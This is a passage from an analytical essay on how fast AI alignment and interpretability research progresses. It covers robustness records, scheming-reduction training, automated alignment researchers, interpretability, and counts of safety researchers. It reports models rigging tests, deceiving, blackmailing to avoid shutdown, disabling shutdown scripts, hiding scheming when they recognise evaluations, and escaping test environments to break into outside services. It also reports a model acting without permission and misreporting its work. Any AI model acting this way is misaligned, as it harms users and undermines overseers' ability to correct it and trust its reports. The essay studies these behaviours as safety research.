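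Ten is an arbitrary number, but the effect is the same as in the earlier 20-part example. Diminishing returns in the record therefore don't show that the success curve has diminishing returns too.

Researchers can also be wrong about whether they have made progress. One defence had a published score of 52.4%, which fell to 18.5% under the standard tests and 7.4% under a further test. Four others on the early leaderboard, published in 2019 and 2020, scored between 0% and 1.4%. Image researchers found this out because anybody could rerun the tests, but alignment researchers might discover a similar mistake only after an AI system is launched.

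Even an accurate score measures only a narrow skill. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in real use. In their demonstration with pictures of thick fog, an ordinary classifier got 74% right and three defended ones got between 22% and 39%, although defended classifiers do better on average across many kinds of damage. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness (2025)* notes that leading models also fail when someone shifts or rotates the picture. Scores are also lower on harder sets of pictures. Bunzel lists 38 defences for a version with 100 categories, and their average score is 32%.

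The leaderboard also excludes defences that use randomness or do extra optimisation on each picture, because nobody has a reliable standard test for them. Progress on these defences wouldn't appear in the record, though Huang and colleagues point out that stronger tests have frequently broken them.

Robust classifiers are also less accurate on unmanipulated images. The record holders' accuracy on these images rose from 87.1% in 2017 to 93.7% in 2024, but the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Bunzel found that the ten most robust classifiers were on average 13 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one. A company might therefore decide not to make its system more robust even if it knows how.

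The results transfer poorly to language models, so neither the 10% a year nor the 90% ceiling can be assumed to apply there. Bartoldson and colleagues saw the lack of a strong defence on such a simple task as a sign that protecting large general-purpose models might be impractical or even impossible, but they didn't test this. Their classifier for tiny pictures already needed more than a fortieth of the computing that they estimate for training a language model with 7 billion parameters. The image test also lets an attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps, and each picture has one correct label out of ten, whereas a chatbot user can type anything and people may disagree about what a good answer would be.

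## Test record: training language models to behave as intended, 2017 to 2026

Good behaviour has no answer key, so researchers first needed a way to show an AI system what they wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. A program learned to predict these choices, and the system learned by trial and error to earn high predicted ratings, a process called reinforcement learning. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complicated new behaviours.

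Five years later, OpenAI used the method on GPT-3, a language model that had been trained to continue text, which doesn't make a model do what a user asks. People wrote example answers and then compared the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning steered it towards the kind they preferred. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters found the new models' answers more appropriate than GPT-3's, and the new models followed explicit constraints in requests more reliably.

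The record is a set of before-and-after measurements, each showing how much one fix reduced one failure. Nobody has run one fixed test on every language model since 2017, as Croce and colleagues did for image classifiers. Developers mostly stopped measuring a problem once they had it under control, and moved on to harder ones. In 2017 researchers were testing whether a simulated robot could learn from people's choices at all, and by 2025 they were testing whether chatbots deceived their users.

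### Covert actions, September 2025

Heavier use of reinforcement learning since 2024 made models behave worse in some ways. Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 method and later led alignment science at Anthropic, lists examples in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often rigged the tests meant to check its code. OpenAI's o1 and o3 deceived people or lied at high rates, and most models then would blackmail someone in a test to avoid a shutdown. Leike was nervous enough in early 2025 to write his colleagues a memo about it.

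OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, then tried to remove one of these failures through training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Because a secret agenda is hard to observe, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They wrote a short list of rules forbidding covert actions and requiring the model to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. They then trained o3 and o4-mini to read the rules and reason about them before acting.

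Other researchers built the tests separately, with different methods and situations, so that a model couldn't do well by remembering its training. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 situations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%, a drop of about 97% for both. For comparison, the error rate of the best image classifiers fell 53% between 2017 and 2024.

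The comparison is biased in favor of the language models, because these researchers chose the situations themselves, whereas the image tests search for the worst case. The 0.4% could be much higher if someone searched for a model's weak points.

The same training did less well on conversations that resembled real use, where the model usually deceives by falsely claiming to have finished a task, such as fixing a user's code. Deceptive answers fell 55%, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two reductions aren't directly comparable because it measured these answers differently, and it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller.

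One possible reason is that the models had become better at recognising tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. The models' awareness of being tested rose after the training against scheming, but also after ordinary reinforcement learning unrelated to scheming, so OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to test.

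The training probably did more than teach o3 to spot tests, but its effect in real use could be well short of the measured drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. Suppose o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and recognised 20% of tests before training and 60% after. Its rate of covert action in the tests it took for real situations would then have fallen from about 16% to 1%, a 16-fold improvement. Recognition after training would have to reach about 97.5% to account for the whole drop.

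A model might also learn to hide its scheming better, which would look the same from outside as stopping. The researchers tried to tell the two apart by reading the models' written reasoning, which works only as long as that reasoning stays readable and honest.

### Audits in late 2025

Leike came to think his memo "didn't age well". His evidence is a test in which one AI model plays out a scenario and tries to make another misbehave, while a third grades the result. The scenario might involve a shopping assistant on the dark web, or a shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the Claude models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved around the same time.

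Some fixes were simple. Anthropic added some example data and training tasks to stop models from blackmailing people in such scenarios, and the rate fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike also reports that his team found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much better at recognising evaluations. After they removed it, the model recognised fewer evaluations and also behaved better, the opposite of what you'd expect if it behaved well only when it knew it was being tested.

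He calls the audit very imperfect but the best measure available. Companies can use it to guide their training, as Anthropic does, but training against a measure for long enough can raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

### AI researchers against ten failures, August 2026

Anthropic then measured how quickly AI systems could do this kind of work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten failures with public tests, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request).

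Five AI research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. Each read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could read one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. The score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. It combined three to five tests, and a method scored zero if it left any of them unimproved.

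Several rules made cheating harder. The AI researchers never saw the test questions, and they couldn't copy a stronger model's behaviour into the one they were training. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and held back one more test for each failure.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that 26% to 96% of the gap was closed, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top method also improved the result on a test the automated researchers hadn't known about. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the automated researchers had only one test to improve on instead of several, their gains didn't carry over to other tests.

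For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. On all seven failures, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and the AIs took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

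The comparison favored the AI researchers, because people couldn't try an idea, see the score and revise it, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts with noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the AI researchers had little to beat. On the other four, they needed 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's ideas. Anthropic puts the best AI method about 20% ahead of the best human one. Leading researchers at the big AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better than these 28 people.

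Running one AI researcher costs about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Five AI researchers working for the full 48 hours cost less than one person working for eight. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. If the curves measure research time in researcher-years, the field can now buy a great many researcher-years in a week for failures that have a good test.

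Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger system. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures together in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, closed 72%.

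| Test | Change | Share of failures or of the safety gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Training to reason about rules | 97% |
| Deception in realistic chats (OpenAI) | The same training | 55% |
| Ten failures, one at a time, in small models (Anthropic) | Best method from AI researchers | 26% to 96% |
| Ten failures together, early Opus 4.8 (Chen and colleagues) | 2,400 training examples | 65% |

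These are large improvements in a short time, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether they last when a model goes through more reinforcement learning on other tasks. That matters because the failures of early 2025 appeared in models that had just been through a lot of it. Studying failures that appear only when a model works alone for days would take long, expensive experiments, so Chen and colleagues fear that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

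Chen and colleagues found that the AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and excluded those attempts. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors worry more about honest mistakes. AI researchers might do work that looks convincing but contains errors that neither they nor people notice, especially on questions with no clear test. People would then launch a misaligned system believing it was aligned. On such questions, more AI labour could raise confidence faster than it raises the chance of success.

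### Failures that came back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools where that could be unsafe, and reported inaccurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name.

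This is the same kind of failure that OpenAI had cut by half or more a year earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal a partial explanation. The new model was less "lazy", meaning that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. But it is hard to train a model to push through obstacles without also training it to push through those its users put there on purpose. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Chen and colleagues met a similar problem and had to reject fixes for one failure that made another significantly worse.

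That summer, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and broken into outside websites and services. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company concluded the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace the same month.

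The shelving shows that failure rates don't fall steadily from one model to the next. They rose with the reinforcement learning of early 2025, fell later that year, and rose again in at least one much stronger model. This doesn't prove that the earlier gains weren't real. OpenAI has not published how large the regression was, and a single model may have had a badly balanced training run. The company plans to find the cause and to train later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, with rewards for the correct behaviour. Its own tests also caught the problem before release, as Bostrom's model assumes tests sometimes will.

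### Researchers who changed their estimates

In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, responded to the good results of 2025 by lowering his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

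Dalrymple explains his reasons in *Dialogue*, a written debate. He used to see AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, as strong evidence that a machine can be a brilliant strategist with no moral sense. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to build a capable system involves teaching it nearly all human concepts, including what it means to be good. He thinks models grasped this concept somewhere between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and that alignment is therefore much easier than he had expected.

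Dalrymple's opponent in the debate said that models still regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agreed that they often try to deceive users, and partly blamed the hostile instructions that companies give them. Much of his evidence comes from long conversations with models, which other people can't easily check. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 podcast interview with an introduction written by an AI model, gives his estimate as under 5%, down from 70-something percent in 2022. He said his evidence was too personal to pass on. He also thought Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps in the wrong direction, and that their successor, Fable 5, was back on track. The interview took place before that summer's break-ins became public.

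Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that models turn bad much less easily than the old theories predicted. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers and hid it. The rate of this behavior fell to almost 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they encouraged it, which suggests to him that the model was trying to do what it thought its managers wanted. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave built a lie detector that reads a model's internal state, trained the model against it, and cut lying from 25% to 5%.

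Despite his resignation, Garriga-Alonso wrote in a comment on Evan Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that "we'd be in terrible shape" if everyone working on alignment quit, but that the current level of effort seems to be enough. On that view, research as a whole is worth a great deal, while an extra year or extra staff adds little. On his profile for MATS, a research training programme, he calls alignment solved for current kinds of models but says that people still have to forecast what future systems will look like and fix their problems in advance.

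These changes of mind are weak evidence about the slope of the curve. Dalrymple's estimate of the risk fell from 50% to 8%, about three and a half bits in log-odds, but he doesn't attribute most of that fall to a year's alignment research. He learned that the problem was easier than he had thought. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, he moved probability from large values of D to amounts of work that the field has already done. But by his new estimate, all future alignment work together can lower the risk of extinction by at most 5 to 8 percentage points, compared with 40 or 50 by his old one.

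Other estimates remain high. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes the alarm that followed largely to millions of people discovering that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

### The reply: stronger systems may fail differently

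Leike shares much of Dalrymple's optimism and thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read a model's output and judge whether it is good, which lets them write training data, check transcripts and evaluate progress. Once models do things people don't understand, improving them would be like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on a related problem, how to supervise tasks that have no clear right answer, and Leike says the company didn't make much progress.

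He proposes avoiding the hardest problem for as long as possible. In his view, people need to align only a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and whose work they can still read. That system can then work on aligning its successors. Garriga-Alonso also expects each generation to help align the next. In the recorded debate *Will we get alignment by default*, Simon Lermen objects that humanity may get only one attempt and that present methods are too weak to scale.

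Hubinger thinks most current models are well aligned, and he agrees that using each model to help align the next is the main plan and has a reasonable chance of working. He fears that a misaligned model that helps design its successor could align the successor to itself instead of to people, without needing to take over anything. He also expects the gap between successive models to widen, making the older model a worse supervisor each time. A reader who had worked on an index of AI capabilities disagreed, because the index rises in a roughly straight line, which suggests that the gap stays constant.

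The dispute about gaps matters a good deal for how reassuring the record is. If each handover has a 1% chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance that six handovers all go well is 94%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and doubles with each handover, the chance is 49%. After three handovers the two figures are 97% and 93%, so three early successes would do little to show which assumption is right.

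Even a good result might fall short of the safety standards society sets for other technologies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Transformer's readers, in effect, that safe AI is possible but that companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the standards for nuclear reactors. A millionfold reduction would take roughly four successive reductions as large as the one for covert actions, or about 130 years at a reduction of 10% a year.

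### Two curves and the value of a year

For failures that researchers can already test, the record looks like the fast-progress end of Bostrom's table, where the best delays are shorter than two years. AI researchers closed most of a gap in two days, so the useful delay might be a few months. Somebody who believes that every dangerous failure will have a good test before launch should want a short delay and see little value in a fifth year of delay.

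The record contains no slope for failures that appear only in stronger systems, because nobody can measure how often a failure occurs before a system exists that shows it. For these failures, the timing of an added year of research matters much more, and the events of 2026 are evidence both for and against Bostrom's case for pausing after a system exists. OpenAI learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults because it had built the model, and a halt a year earlier would have left them undiscovered. But some of that summer's break-ins happened during testing, before any release that a pause could have delayed.

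Alignment research and AI capability both advance each year, so a failure rate can stay level even while researchers make fast progress. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes a similar pattern, in which alignment improves with capability but too slowly for the higher stakes. A delay that stopped capability from growing would let the research catch up, so yearly comparisons between new models understate how much a year of delay would help fix known failures. Barak doubts that one clever idea is all alignment needs, and expects it to take repeated rounds of experiments, which need time. But he thinks a pause is impractical and isn't confident that governments would use one well.

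To see how the two curves combine, suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of disaster from known failures and a separate 30% chance from unknown ones, so its chance of success is 56%. Suppose also that research removes 90% of the known risk each year. The table gives the chance of success for two rates of progress on the unknown risk: 2% a year, Bostrom's figure for his slow period, and 25% a year, his figure for fast progress.

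| Delay | Unknown risk falls 2% a year | Unknown risk falls 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 56% |
| 1 year | 69% | 76% |
| 2 years | 71% | 83% |
| 3 years | 72% | 87% |

The first year adds at least 13 percentage points in either case, mostly because of the known failures. The third year adds 0.7 points in one case and 4.4 in the other. People who disagree about a long delay therefore disagree mainly about the unknown failures. Tests like those of 2025 and 2026 would show the same steep decline whoever was right.

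## Test record: understanding what happens inside neural networks, 2017 to 2026

Interpretability researchers study what the activity in a neural network represents and what the network computes with it. This could reveal a failure that a model doesn't show when it recognises a test. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, and passes it on through connections of different strengths, called weights. Developers can read all these numbers, but they aren't labelled with what they represent. With reliable labels, researchers could look for an intention to deceive before a model acted on it, so this work might reduce the risk from unknown failures.

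Researchers have never agreed on a score for interpretability, so its record consists of new abilities, scattered measurements and one prominent change of plan.

### Single neurons and small circuits

Feature visualization shows what kind of picture makes a neuron respond. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started with random noise and repeatedly changed the picture to raise the neuron's activation. On its own, this produced meaningless patterns that activated the neuron but never occur in real photographs. The method dates from 2009, and most earlier papers on it had proposed a way to suppress those patterns. The 2017 article made a gradual gain by combining and improving on these techniques.

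"Feature Visualization" (2017) compared pictures generated to show what activates a neuron with real photographs that activated it. One neuron seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, but some of the pictures generated for it had no eyes. The photographs that activated it included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur, so the neuron was mostly detecting fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, which have no obvious common feature. The paper concluded that the method would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself.

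In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied the weights between neurons. They claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that the weights joining them form circuits people can read as small algorithms, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Their main example was a family of curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. Each detector responds to curves at one angle. It receives positive weights from simpler detectors of similar curves and negative weights from detectors of opposite curves.

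They had seven kinds of evidence for this. For example, when they slowly rotated a picture, one detector stopped responding as the next one started. The most demanding check was to set the weights by hand, using only their explanation, and see whether the result behaved like the original. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that their handmade detectors approximated the natural ones over a range of curves and angles.

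This work explained networks to a much higher standard than before, but it covered very little. The circuits often had fewer than a dozen features, and after thousands of hours of studying neurons, Olah and colleagues thought they had only begun to understand one image classifier.

### Sparse autoencoders and a change of plan

Neurons with several unrelated meanings were the main obstacle. InceptionV1 has a car-detecting neuron that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. It lets a network store more features than it has neurons, and causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. But if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

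A sparse autoencoder is a network meant to separate the meanings mixed together in another network's activations. It learns to rebuild those activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, "car" and "dog" become separate entries in the list. By 2024, scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models was one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Around the same time, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported a design that improved the usual trade-off between using few features and rebuilding the activations accurately, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

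The field was making steady progress on that measure, but nobody knew how accurate the rebuilding had to be before it was useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried a practical task. They trained detectors to recognise when a user meant harm, then tested them on disguised requests of a kind the detectors had not seen. A linear probe, which adds up a model's activations with suitable weights, was nearly perfect. A detector that used one feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

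The autoencoders helped the team find a flaw in its data, where harmful and harmless examples differed in their formatting. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features.

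In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress, and saw no sign that the errors of sparse autoencoders would go away. In a July interview with Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had described a more modest hope of identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other methods.

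The team retreated from a goal after learning that the goal was further away than they had thought, although no tool had become worse. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the team moved probability towards larger values of D. A year of good research can therefore lower the estimated chance of success, even though it adds to what people know.

The team also argued that partial understanding can be useful, and its best example affects how to read language models' test results. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model often recognised that it was in a test. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind warns that it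 is hard to tell whether such a change reveals a model's real behaviour or is a side effect of the intervention. Still, the near-disappearance of blackmail from Sonnet 4.5 onwards now looks less complete than it did from the tests alone.

### Language models that companies sell

In 2025, researchers applied circuit tracing to commercial language models, extending the idea of circuits to much larger systems. For one prompt, they draw a graph of the internal features that influenced one another and, ultimately, the answer. The graph explains only that answer, whereas the curve circuits explained how InceptionV1 processes any picture.

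One discovery was that models plan ahead, for example by settling on a word before writing the words that lead up to it. Google DeepMind counts this among the field's real successes and recommends circuit-tracing graphs to anyone who already has the tools to draw them, but it thinks a complete account is far out of reach. Features can be spread over several layers, and when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which hides what the disabled part did. Circuit tracing was a large advance in the kind of system researchers could examine, but there is no good figure for the share of a model's behaviour it explains, because the graphs cover only the prompts that someone chose.

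In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues measured how much activity in a given layer of a Claude model raises the chance that the model will say a particular word, now or later. They did this for every word the model can produce and averaged the results over 1,000 passages of text. This gave them a "lens" that turns the model's activity into a ranked list of words. When Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

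The researchers then tested whether these readings reflect something the model uses. They asked the model to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they swapped its internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, its answer changed to rugby. They also split the model's representation of each concept into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the representation's variation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

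The readable part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a model's activity. Anthropic, where the work was done, reports that Claude still chatted normally without this part but lost its more complex abilities. A researcher looking for a hidden plan might therefore learn a lot from a small part of the network. The lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "fake" in models being tested.

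The findings also led to a new training method. Gurnee and colleagues taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new representations. Successfully predicting a result like this is better evidence of understanding than giving a neuron a plausible label.

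The lens is a gradual improvement on the logit lens, an older and simpler method that shows much of the same structure less reliably, especially in earlier layers. The discovery that a small readable part has so much influence on what the network does is closer to a jump. But the lens mainly covers concepts that fit in a single word or part of a word, and Gurnee and colleagues believe it captures the underlying structure only approximately.

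### Results that expire

The success curves in the first section never fall, because they assume that a result stays useful until launch. Interpretability results may not, because the systems keep changing. Researchers can't learn what a neuron in Claude does from a label for a neuron in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if different networks turned out to have little in common, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". By late 2025, Google DeepMind found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act on their own.

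Changes to models can also weaken the simplest method, reading a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind used this method to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and once the researchers clarified this, it always complied. OpenAI's check for hidden scheming also depended on written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. OpenAI had changed part of the model's architecture, but its chief scientist expects monitoring to get harder for other reasons too, according to Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (2026).

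To see what this does to a curve, suppose researchers produce r units of useful results each year, and a fraction d of the existing stock expires each year. After t years, they have

S(t) = (r/d) · (1 − (1 − d)^t).

The stock levels off at r/d, however long they work. The table uses 10 new units a year.

| Years of research | Stock if nothing expires | Stock if 5% expires a year | Stock if 20% expires a year |
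|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 34 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 45 |
| 20 | 200 | 128 | 49 |

After ten years, the stock grows by 10 units in the next year if nothing expires, by 6 if 5% expires each year, and by about 1 if 20% does. Someone looking only at the stock in the last column would see sharply diminishing returns, even though the researchers are just as productive as before. If a new architecture suddenly made half the stock useless, the curve would fall that year.

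The timing of a delay then matters as much as its length. If results expire only because systems change, a year spent studying an unchanging system adds the full 10 units, even in the last column. If development then resumes for ten years before launch, only about 1 of those units remains. This is a second reason to schedule research time late, besides the burst of progress Bostrom expects once the real system exists.

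### The case that methods carry over

Many results do hold across different systems. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different designs, and some simple features also formed in classifiers trained on a different set of photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on Sonnet 4.5 but confirmed their key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a researcher reproduced a small example on an open model not made by Anthropic. The lens uses a model's internal activity, so it might still work on models whose written reasoning has become less informative.

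These cases are encouraging, but most involve closely related models. The three Claude models come from one company and were released within months of one another. A network that processes its activity in a different order could be a harder test.

The methods seem to last longer than the findings. Google DeepMind's autoencoders got better at spotting harmful requests after further training on chat data, so the method transferred but the original autoencoders needed more work. The team thinks that most findings about today's models won't apply directly to future ones, and that the findings are mainly useful for showing which methods work. If so, a yearly loss of 5% might be reasonable for the methods and 20% for the detailed findings, though nobody has measured either rate.

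Sudden advances are a separate problem for curves that assume steady progress. A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and imagined Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Google DeepMind replies, in effect, that research without regular checks on real tasks is too easy to get wrong, as its own work on autoencoders showed. It would keep those checks even if AGI were 20 years away.

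But the team's plans depend on the time available. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, because AGI might arrive by then. It can't rule out that more time and investment would make a complete account of a network possible. A guaranteed ten-year delay could make that goal worth pursuing again. Ten one-year delays, each agreed at the last minute, would give researchers the same amount of time but little reason to start on it.

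## How much research has been done and how far along it is

On the Pareto curve, the value of another year depends on how much research the field has already done. People have counted the field's staff and its papers, but their paper counts differ by a factor of about 200, mostly because they define the field differently.

### Counting people and papers

A September 2025 count lists 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with about 620 full-time staff. An earlier count found about 300 people in 2022. Growth since 2010 fits a rate of 21% a year. If that rate held throughout, technical staff had put in roughly 3,300 researcher-years by 2025, and the total was doubling every 3.6 years. Another 500 people worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

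The count probably misses many people because it leaves out academics and engineers who do safety work at organisations not known for it. A member of one university group on the list said it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts papers and uses a much broader definition. It defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects, which includes explainable and unbiased systems as well as alignment with human intentions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with yearly output up 312%. An earlier edition of ETO's *Research Almanac* reported 31,270 for 2017 to 2022. Dropping 2017 and adding 2023 thus raised the total by almost 14,000, so 2023 alone supplied at least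 30% of the later total, unless ETO also reclassified older work. Safety made up about 2% of AI research in both editions, because the rest of the field was growing too.

ETO's rules make its program less likely to count articles that mainly reframe a problem or define questions for later research. People who place alignment near P versus NP on Chris Olah's scale think the field needs that kind of work, so the largest count may leave out the work they consider most important.

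A narrower count covers three large machine-learning conferences. A language model classified every accepted paper by its title and abstract, labeling 9 as AI safety in 2019 and 744 in 2025. The total for 2019 to 2023 was 215. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) also covered informal work and collected 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Together, new preprints and posts rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, and posts grew much faster.

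| What people counted | Period | Growth over the period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at safety organisations | 2010–2025 | About 17-fold | 21% |
| Safety articles, ETO's broad definition | 2018–2023 | 4.1-fold | 33% |
| Preprints and Alignment Forum posts | 2017–2022 | More than 20-fold | More than 80% |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019–2025 | 83-fold | 109% |

Under the Pareto curve with an exponent of 0.3, the remaining chance of failure falls by 5.6% a year if total research grows by 21% a year, and by 20% a year if it grows by 109%.

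The staff count is probably a better guide to effort than the paper count. A known safety organisation or funder backed five of the nine conference papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 in 2026. Most of the growth in papers came from researchers elsewhere in machine learning, some of whom may have been doing similar work before anyone called it safety.

Funding is harder to count, partly because companies do much of the research in-house. Of the conference papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than 10. The field's growth outside the companies during a pause could therefore depend largely on one donor.

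### Work that has to be done in sequence

Hiring can't speed up research in which each step has to wait for the one before. Nate Soares illustrated this in 2022 with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of them side by side, in pieces of five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, and a larger team could not finish sooner.

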